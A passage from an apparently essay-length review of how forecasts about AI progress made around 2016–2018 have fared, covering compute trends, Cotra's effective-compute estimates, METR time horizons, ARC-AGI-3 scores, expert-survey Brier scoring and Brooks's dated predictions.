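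Mitchell disputed what such results meant. She and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models the same kind of puzzle with the alphabet in a scrambled order. People still did well, but the models' scores fell sharply, which suggested that the models relied on having seen ordinary alphabetical sequences. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles required counting positions in a list, a known weakness of these models, and that GPT-4 performed about as well as people once it could write and run code. Companies have since replaced the models in question, but the underlying dispute is about whether solving the puzzles shows a general ability to see analogies, which the puzzles represent only on a small scale. Even on a cautious reading, it is hard to argue that the total advance since 2012 was only 3.5 points.

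The estimate for language processing was more clearly wrong. Cardie's 20% implies about 13 further points by 2026, but within a few years of GPT-2's poor summaries, language models were writing reports and software. Robotic grasping supports Hanson better, because AI systems are still less competent with objects than with text. Murray Shanahan estimated 10% for knowledge representation, but it is unclear what human level would mean in that subfield. Overall, the old estimates were poor guides to the following decade in the subfields that deep learning transformed, which included some of the most important ones.

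### The first promises and the later slumps

Hanson also argued that people had repeatedly and wrongly believed that machines were about to do everything. Muehlhauser (2016) examined this history for Open Philanthropy by reading several histories of AI and tracing well-known predictions to their original sources.

Early predictions about AI were indeed too optimistic, especially between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than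 50. Well over half therefore chose a period that ended without such a machine.

Some of the most famous examples are unreliable. Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in many jobs. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained many other errors.

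After an official report in 1966 found no prospect of machines translating general scientific texts, the American government cancelled its translation projects. In 1973 a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. A second boom followed in the 1980s, based on expert systems, which were programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1984, near the height of this boom, researchers coined the term "AI winter" to warn one another that exaggerated promises might lead to another fall in funding.

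Muehlhauser concluded that the second boom was mainly about useful, narrow products. Few experts after about 1973 spoke of human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. The record contains only one clear episode of over-optimism about human-level AI, which considerably weakens the common argument that researchers have always thought it was twenty years away.

One feature of that episode should still have worried a forecaster in 2016. Some early researchers believed that a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that whoever understood great chess playing would have found them. Karnofsky's hope for a few general methods looks rather similar, but deep learning had already worked on photographs, speech and games, whereas the early researchers expected chess methods to work on other problems before they had done so. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised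 the AI methods of that decade. Muehlhauser found him largely right, for roughly the right reasons, though few in the field had engaged with him. Muehlhauser thought he would probably have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time, but could not be sure.

### The bust that Hanson predicted

In December 2016, seven months after Karnofsky's forecast, Hanson predicted that the new boom would end like the others. *This AI boom will also bust* compares deep learning to an invention that improves only the largest water pipes, which makes for impressive demonstrations even though most of the value of pipes lies in the many small ones. Hanson had heard that most companies needed only simple statistics on properly cleaned data, and that many lost money by using fashionable methods on small problems. He argued that if deep learning were about to automate half of all jobs, businesses should already have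 been seeing astonishing success with it in many areas. He accepted that self-driving vehicles might displace most drivers within a few decades, but automation on that scale had happened before. He thought ten more occupations of that size would have to disappear in the same period for automation to clearly exceed the historical record.

He concluded that the technology could not "remake the world economy in two decades", and that to the extent that the boom rested on such hopes, it "must soon bust". The first claim remains open until 2036. The second has failed on any ordinary meaning of "soon", because the boom was far larger nearly ten years later. Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan analysis from October 2026, in which 42 AI-related companies accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in America's main share index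 since early 2024. On 19 November, the newsletter writer Zvi noted in *AI #195* (2026) that Anthropic was due to list its shares that day.

By then there were also signs of strain. Krugman wrote in *After the Bubble Bursts* that shares in the biggest builders of data centres had fallen 27% from their peak, and that insurance against AI companies failing to repay their debts had become much more expensive. He did not know whether this was the turning point. A crash in 2027 would be too late to count as "soon", but it would support Hanson's wider claim that such booms end badly.

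He also never said exactly what would count as a bust. In an online discussion called *another ai winter*, one participant thought a company cutting a fifth of its staff to concentrate on research would be little evidence of a winter. Another replied that a retreat from applications to research is just what a winter looks like.

Hanson has since defended the same conclusion for a different reason. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post that was online by April 2025, he classes AI as a general purpose technology ("GPT"), like steam power and electricity. He argues that such technologies take decades to affect the whole economy because businesses must reorganise around them, and that AI will take decades to noticeably affect economic growth or employment. He again expects the boom to end "soon". His 2016 argument depended on deep learning having few profitable uses, but the newer one relies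 on slow adoption and is compatible with AI having a great many.

A crash would be weak evidence about whether AI will transform society. Planet Money points out that railways were revolutionary even though the collapse of the railway boom set off the Panic of 1873. Krugman expects that a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession and keep unemployment high for several years. Hanson's bust, if severe enough, could itself be a large problem for society within the twenty years, though for reasons quite different from those that worried Karnofsky.

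## Whether the pace held and spread beyond perception

Karnofsky and the sceptics disagreed first about whether the gains in recognising images and speech would continue, and whether the same methods would reach language, reasoning and action. Hanson expected human-level machines to take a century or more, while Brooks and Marcus thought deep learning had limits that further work of the same kind would not remove. Computing power is a good place to start, because researchers had measured its growth by 2018 and anyone could extrapolate the trend.

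### A trend that broke almost at once

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", estimated the training compute of well-known systems, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. Where a paper described its network fully, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the chips' speed, which it usually assumed was a third of their maximum. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10^19.

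From 2012 the compute of the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than tenfold a year. Between 1959 and 2012 it had doubled about every two years. The last system in the series, the Go program AlphaGo Zero of October 2017, took about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet:

0.0058 × 300,000 ≈ 1,740 petaflop/s-days ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 operations.

Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model 93 months later, in July 2025. Doubling every 3.4 months over that period would mean growth by a factor of about 170 million, so the largest training run of mid-2025 should have taken about 2.6 × 10^31 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these figures, estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 and lists it as the largest known run. The extrapolation is too high by a factor of about 50,000.

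Companies now publish little about training, and Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* labels some of its estimates "speculative", but even a tenfold error would hardly matter here. The choice of starting point matters more, because AlphaGo Zero used a lot of compute for its time, but a line through the middle of OpenAI's data would still have overshot roughly a thousandfold.

A careful reader could have predicted the slowdown in compute growth. According to OpenAI, the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Unless chips became much cheaper, tenfold annual growth would take a $5 million bill past $1 trillion in just over five years. In a July guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) warned that such experiments would quickly become unaffordable. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, from 2021,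 reported that compute for the largest runs had doubled less than once in the previous three years, after doubling about ten times in the three years before.

The trend was also ambiguous evidence while it lasted. Most people took it as a sign that very capable AI would come sooner, but Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointed out that it could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. If the decade's successes had taken 300,000 times more computation, each was more expensive than it looked, and progress ought to slow once budgets stopped growing so fast.

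### Why capability kept rising

Budgets did stop growing so fast, but AI kept improving, partly because compute kept growing, though more slowly. Compute rose about 3,300-fold from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, doubling every eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Developers also shifted large training runs to more useful tasks. Training AlphaGo Zero took 10^23 operations and produced a program that could only play Go. GPT-3, trained in 2020 with a broadly similar number, could attempt almost any task that people do in writing. Between the two, the overall record for training computation hardly rose, while the largest run on text grew about a hundredfold.

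The remaining reason is that developers learned to reach the same ability with less computation. Researchers multiply training compute by this gain in efficiency and call the result effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of a small OpenAI model from 2025 that was trained with the same amount of compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on a broad exam-style test. Its best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because companies rarely disclose compute, benchmarks go out of date quickly, and developers may tune models to the tests.

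Much of the gain probably comes from better training data, such as filtered text and examples generated by other models. Some comes from designs whose advantage grows with scale. In one experiment, the network design behind GPT-2 and its successors was 6 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute. If that pattern holds, some seemingly independent progress in software depends on training runs getting larger, and would slow if their growth slowed.

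### What Cotra's model got right and wrong

Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors model, which Davidson extended in 2023, required a forecast of effective compute. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten compares the yearly growth that Cotra and Davidson expected with Epoch AI's later estimates. The first expected figure below is the total divided by the expected algorithmic progress.

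| Yearly growth | Expected | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, so she more or less foresaw the build-up of data centres. She left out the growing length of training runs, which explains some of the shortfall in the first row. But algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in the total, in proportional terms. The error compounds, so growth of twelve powers of ten takes 22 years at a rate of 3.6 times a year, but only 12 years at 10.7 times a year.

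Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition. Two OpenAI researchers trained six networks dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and found that the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can tune their methods to a fixed test but not to a system nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her forecasting model than on any other.

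The adjustment was reasonable in principle but in the wrong direction. By 2019 AlexNet's accuracy was easy to reach and most of the compute savings had already been made, while harder tasks had more room for improvement. The same research contained a hint of this. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that the compute needed for a given quality of translation fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three later estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months.

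Her estimate was fairly clearly too low, since even the low end of Epoch AI's range for efficiency is above 1.3, but the size of her error remains uncertain. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a recalculation of Davidson's model, puts the growth of effective compute at 12 times a year instead of 2.5. But updating these growth rates accounts for only about half of the change in its forecast. The rest comes from a guess that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research.

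Events have therefore tested Cotra's growth rates but not her estimates of how much compute transformative AI would need. Alexander believes those estimates fit how far AI has come and how far it seems to have left to go, but this is only his impression. Yudkowsky had objected that some new kind of method would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander saw nothing that disruptive by 2026, only a bend in the trend in 2024, when developers began to have models reason at length before answering.

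### One text predictor, many tasks

The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in May 2020 was the first strong evidence that more computation could produce more general systems, not only better specialists like AlphaGo Zero. GPT-2 did badly on most of the tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for. GPT-3 was over 100 times larger, but it was also trained to predict the next piece of text.

A user could give GPT-3 a task by writing it down. Suppose the text lists three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word. The most likely continuation is the French for the fourth word, so a model that predicts text well will translate it. The model's weights don't change, and the next user can ask for a summary or a line of code in the same way. Ordinary text records so many human activities that a network trained to predict it has to learn something about most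 of them.

Few people were impressed by GPT-3 at first. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls much scoffing at the expense of training such a large model for moderate gains in test scores. But the breadth of those gains mattered more to the dispute of the 2010s than any single score. Brooks had thought that each new problem needed its own custom-built system, whereas GPT-3 needed only a few lines of text for each. One change, mostly in size, had improved many skills at once. This fits Karnofsky's idea of a few general methods, and would have been a strange coincidence if each skill had required its own invention.

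Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written in 2023 after GPT-4, argued that AI progress was narrower than it looked. Reading comprehension, writing code and passing the bar exam cover different subjects, but a new employee could do any of them in the first five minutes at work, and a qualified person could do each piece in a few minutes without going back to revise. Success at these tasks therefore didn't imply success at a different kind of task, just as winning four tennis tournaments doesn't suggest that a player can win the Tour de France. This objection was useful because it could be tested. If it was right, models should have gone on failing at long tasks that require planning and revision.

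### Task length and its ceiling

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures almost exactly this. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures difficulty, and doesn't mean that the model works for that long or can do half of everything people do in that time.

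The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, 9 seconds for GPT-3 and about 4 minutes for GPT-4. By February 2026 it was around 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A few months later METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. When a model passes nearly every task, it fails too few to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half. At least for software, the limit of a few minutes that Second Thoughts described no longer holds.

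The speed of the rise is less certain than the rise itself. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on the previous set of tasks, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by about 20%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which probably exaggerated their progress in those years but can't explain the later climb from about one hour to more than twelve.

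On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

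### A combined index and a set of unfamiliar games

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, so it doesn't depend on any one set of tasks. A statistical model estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs, and old tests can be dropped once all models pass them. The points have no natural meaning, so the index can show whether progress is speeding up but not how close AI is to human ability. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose roughly 10 points a year from March 2023 (GPT-4, about 126) to August 2025 (GPT-5, 150), then roughly 16 points a year to September 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 167).

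METR used the same index in a study of Anthropic published in early November 2026. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the study found capabilities had advanced about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released, and the published version leaves out key evidence, so outsiders can confirm that progress has continued but not yet that its pace has doubled.

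ARC-AGI-3 tests generality more directly. It consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The best AI system scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own announcement highlighted a score of 99.9%.

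The two figures come from different harnesses, the programs that show the game to the model and pass back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did three times as well when it could keep its past reasoning and compress older material. With these settings, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first.

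The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing companies, and the 99.9% is closer to what a customer could achieve with the right settings. Some earlier failures evidently came from poor memory rather than an inability to work out the rules. By either figure, a gain of more than 60 points in six months on unfamiliar puzzles is hard to explain if these systems only repeat what they have seen. The games are still short and tidy, though, and a wasted move only lowers the score.

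Results outside software are also broader than most sceptics of 2017 would have predicted. In January 2026 Cotra made ten forecasts about what AI would do that year and scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Several systems had got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions. General-purpose models had finished two Pokémon games without special training for them. She judged that AI overall was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and she couldn't find a clear case of it planning a child's birthday party from start to finish. She added that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which favours machines.

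### Unreliable work, slow robots and a receding finish

Tasks like planning a wedding remain difficult for AI because they take months, other people keep changing their minds, and no program can check whether the seating plan is tactful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and AI has improved most in these areas. In METR's November tests, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

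Reliability is a separate weakness. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at over 14 hours for a 50% success rate, but only about one hour for 80%. The 14-hour figure greatly overstates the gain to an employer who has to check every result because the system fails half the time on tasks of that length.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap between tests and real work is growing. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. The length of the tasks AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's chart. This evidence is important because it comes from companies with strong reasons to use AI well. But it covers only a few months, and little of it comes from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. It also concerns how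 fast AI's abilities are growing in practice, and Naam still calls those abilities impressive.

Physical work has changed least. A speaker on Yudkowsky's 2017 panel named putting away clean dishes as too hard for AI. That was a safe prediction, and household robots have since improved far more slowly than language models. The web has no record of hand movements comparable to its text, and a robot that learns by trial and error works slowly and breaks things. Factories are easier because the objects and their positions vary less. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind robot sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. At that rate per dish, a robot would empty a 40-piece dishwasher without a mistake only about one time in five.

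Second Thoughts argues that such disappointments occur because people discover the full size of some problems only while solving them. Developers of self-driving cars had to master keeping in lane before they could encounter fire hoses, wet concrete and people who put traffic cones on the bonnet. Each success in AI may likewise expose requirements that nobody had listed, leaving almost as much work as before.

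This is a good reason to distrust anyone who counts down the remaining obstacles, including Karnofsky's six young researchers. It is a weaker argument for a distant date, because it would apply equally well one year before success and fifty years before. The essay also concedes that particular jobs often turn out not to need general intelligence. That concession matters a lot here, because AI could cause large social problems by doing only some of those jobs.

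### What would settle the point

By late 2026, the methods of the 2010s, with much more computation and some important additions, had succeeded in language, mathematics and programming. Sceptics who thought this unlikely within ten years were wrong. It is still disputed whether these methods will also succeed in long projects whose results no computer can check, and in physical work in places a robot has not seen before.

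Independent testers could settle this by fixing the tasks in advance and choosing work that people need done rather than work that is easy to score. A general-purpose system might have to run a hundred real events from the first email to the final bill, or a robot might have to put away the dishes in a hundred unfamiliar kitchens, succeeding nine times in ten without special preparation for each case. Passing several such tests by the early 2030s would largely refute the claim that progress was narrow. If scores stay low while models handle month-long programming tasks, Brooks and Marcus will have been right about a large part of human work. AI companies could provide better evidence much sooner by publishing how often their systems finish real assignments without help, using a common definition.

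A different test will be whether the pace lasts once growth in computing power slows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* predicts that the leading companies will take a much larger share of the world's AI chips within a few years, after which their growth will depend on how fast factories can make more. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, the figure OpenAI gave in 2018 for annual spending on all hardware worldwide. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts slower gains in task length once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing budgets. If ability keeps rising at the present rate after compute growth slows, better methods and AI's own contribution to research must be driving it. If ability slows too, the fast progress since 2012 will look more like the result of a spending increase that nobody can repeat.

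## How dated forecasts have scored

Nobody can yet check Karnofsky's 10% forecast for 2036 or Hanson's forecast of centuries. But in the same years, other people forecast dates for smaller achievements, such as a machine writing a good school essay, and many of those dates have passed. Worried people and sceptics both had to predict when AI would reach a given level, and the accuracy of these smaller forecasts is some of the best evidence on whether anyone could.

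### The survey of 2016

The largest set of such dates comes from the 2016 survey that also produced the fractional-progress answers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey went to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016, just as Karnofsky published his forecast. The invitation did not mention the subject, so people with strong views on the future of AI had no special reason to answer. Those who replied differed little from those who didn't in seniority, citations or country of origin.

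Here HLMI meant machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much stricter standard than Walsh's "most human professions". On average, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

The team got these dates by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. Both steps involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Averaging gives a minority who expect HLMI soon a lot of influence over the early dates. If one person in ten were certain of HLMI by 2025 and the other nine ruled it out, the average would be 10%. The median respondent put the 10% date 15 years away, compared with 9 years in the averaged forecast.

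The wording of the question had an even larger effect. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers for each version:

- Some people had to name the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance, and they put it 40 years away. Others had to give the chance of HLMI within 40 years, and they said 30%.
- Another group first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then the automation of all occupations. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation of labour can't logically come later than HLMI. Yet its average 50% date was 122 years away.
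- For a period of twenty years, the median answer was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation of labour.

The typical researcher who answered the direct question therefore gave the same 10% for 2036 as Karnofsky, and for a more demanding level of AI. This supports his forecast only weakly, because rewording the question made the figure a thousand times smaller. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citations made no clear difference. These people attended the same conferences and could read the same papers, so much of the gap probably came from attitudes rather than evidence.

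Grace's team also asked how HLMI would affect humanity in the long run. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, 10% to a bad one, 25% to a good one and 20% to an extremely good one. Nearly half wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and 12% wanted less. The 5% is conditional on HLMI existing, so it is not a forecast for 2036. Multiplying it by the 10% chance of HLMI within twenty years gives 0.5%. This is only a rough guide, because HLMI that arrived early might be more dangerous, and it excludes any harm from weaker AI.

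### Nine expected, ten judged met

The same researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with what AI had publicly done by February 2023. Because a feasible milestone could take a year to achieve, he checked forecasts only for the first five and a half years after the survey. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine milestones to become feasible in that time, and he counted ten that had.

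Matching totals could hide many errors on individual milestones, so Levermore also calculated a Brier score. This is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not. The squared gaps are

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09,

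and the score is their average, 0.065. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the gaps discourages exaggeration. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

AI Impacts published two versions of the analysis, both dated 1 March 2023 and neither with a correction notice. Levermore gives the researchers a score of 0.21 in the version on its website and 0.19 in the version on its blog. It is therefore unclear which he considers current, but 0.21 is better supported, because his published verdicts produce it. Under his rounding rule, the researchers had given about 10% to 18 milestones that AI did not reach and to six that it did. They had given 50% to seven, which score 0.25 either way, and 90% to one that AI reached. The average is

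(18 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 0.01) ÷ 32 ≈ 0.21.

A single verdict can change the score noticeably. If Levermore had ruled that AI missed one of the six milestones it reached despite forecasts that it probably would not, the score would have been 0.19. He counted beating professional testers at all Atari games as unmet, although DeepMind had announced in 2020 that a program beat the standard human score in all 57 games of the usual test set. Accepting that claim would raise the score to 0.24. Levermore acknowledged that his verdicts were partly subjective and was 90% confident that the true number of milestones met was between 7 and 15. He also counted only public results, so he may have missed milestones that laboratories could have achieved.

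Levermore concluded that the researchers had done a fairly good job. That is fair for the total number of milestones reached, but they were much worse at predicting which would come first. Someone who knew only that AI would reach about nine of the 32 milestones, and gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. Levermore's rounding doesn't explain this, since reading each probability off a straight line between the researchers' answers also gives 0.22.

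To test whether the researchers had been too hopeful or too cautious overall, Levermore lengthened and shortened all their forecast times by a factor of 1.5, so that a milestone expected in six years would come in nine or four. The blog gives scores of 0.26 or 0.27 for both changes, while the website gives 0.26 or 0.27 for later dates and 0.29 for earlier ones. Repeating the test with his published verdicts and rounding rule gives scores of about 0.24 and 0.25, which are smaller differences. The original dates score best each time, which suggests that the researchers had the overall pace about right, but one or two changed verdicts could reverse the result.

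AI progressed faster than the forecasters expected with language and code, and more slowly with robots and games. The six milestones that AI reached despite being given less than an even chance included transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. Those given at least an even chance that did not happen included folding laundry and winning at *StarCraft* and *Angry Birds*. Abilities can also appear abruptly, which makes their timing hard to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that language models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

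### Essays, translation and mathematics since then

Two of the survey's headline dates, 2024 for translation and 2026 for school essays, have passed since Levermore judged both milestones unmet in February 2023. The essay had to earn high marks in a high-school history class and pass a plagiarism detector. Later in 2023, Steffen Herbold and colleagues reported that teachers rated ChatGPT's argumentative essays higher than those of secondary-school students. Those were not history essays, but history would probably not have been much harder. The essays would also pass a check for copied text. Schools now have programs that look for AI's style, but the survey question did not mention that kind of check.

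AI therefore reached this milestone about three years before the headline date, but that date combines two very different sets of answers. Researchers asked to name a year gave AI an even chance of writing the essays by 2023, which was almost exactly right. Those asked for probabilities gave it a 25% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance only by 2036.

Translation is harder to judge because the question covered most types of text and most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic. *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*, the 2024 findings of the field's main annual contest, holds machine translation (MT) to a professional standard, but the survey required only the level of a fluent speaker with no training as a translator. Language models had probably reached that level by about 2024, so the forecast date looks accurate.

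The dates for mathematics look far too late. Forecasters who named years gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, by 2051, and of routinely proving theorems fit for top journals by 2066. The Olympiad scores and settled research questions that Cotra listed in 2026 don't exactly meet either description, but they make dates 25 and 40 years away very hard to defend.

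The researchers considered their own jobs especially safe, giving a median 1% chance that machines could do an AI researcher's work better and more cheaply within twenty years. Those twenty years have not passed, but Redwood Research already gives full automation of AI research a far higher chance by an earlier date.

### A median that moved 19 years

AI Impacts repeated the survey three times. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but the results did not appear until September 2026. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) states that almost all the 2023 questions were the same as in 2016 and 2022, and it is the source for the 2022 and 2023 dates for full automation of labour. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the HLMI dates for all four rounds.

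| Round | People | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In eight years, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. The fact that HLMI had not yet arrived should, on its own, have moved the expected date later. The 2016 average gave a 10% chance of HLMI before 2025. Someone who learned only that it had not arrived by then would rule out those years, and their new 50% date would be the year by which the 2016 average gave a 55% chance, some time after 2061. The forecasts moved earlier instead, so either researchers saw faster progress than they had expected or different people were answering.

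The largest shift in the forecasts, 12 years earlier between two surveys only fourteen months apart, came just after the release of ChatGPT, so news about AI is a likelier cause than the change in the sample. Some dates for single milestones moved even more. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) reports that the date for a bestselling book by AI moved from after 2050 to just before 2030 between the same two surveys. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 covered two conferences, and the later ones covered six conferences and journals. About 10% of the people invited in 2024 replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

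If one popular product can move an estimate by a decade or two, the estimate was not well founded. Three successive revisions to earlier dates also suggest that researchers had been adjusting too slowly, because forecasters who take full account of the evidence should be as likely to move a date later as earlier. Three revisions are too few to establish this, and they don't show that 2042 is right or that the next date will be earlier still. The old inconsistency also remains, since full automation of labour is still forecast for 56 years after HLMI and the survey has no full explanation for the gap.

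Small teams of forecasters have reversed direction within a year. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI Futures Project moved its dates for the full automation of coding three to five years later, partly because it expected less help from AI in the meantime. Kokotajlo moved back to an earlier date within months, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) the project moved its dates slightly earlier again. The references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) list a November update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

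Researchers' answers about risk have changed less than the headlines suggest. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, doubled from 5% to 10%. But the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3% (the 2023 mean is quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). People tend to give round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can double if only a few change their answers.

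The 2024 survey also asked researchers what worried them about the next thirty years, which is closer to the question of large social problems. Portfolio reports that 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and about 70% had that level of concern about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46% were as concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers don't show how likely the researchers thought each problem was, but they worried more about how people would use AI than about losing control of it.

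### Brooks and "no earlier than"

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that most of the events would not happen before a given year and that some would happen by a given year. He marked a few as "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" fails only if the event happens before 2028, so it passes even if the event never happens. Someone who attaches such dates to every heavily promoted invention will have an excellent record whenever technology is slow, without showing that they can predict when things will happen.

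Brooks's review from the middle of 2026 is a good example. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks settled seven predictions early. Six were of the "no earlier than" type, and he counted all six as correct:

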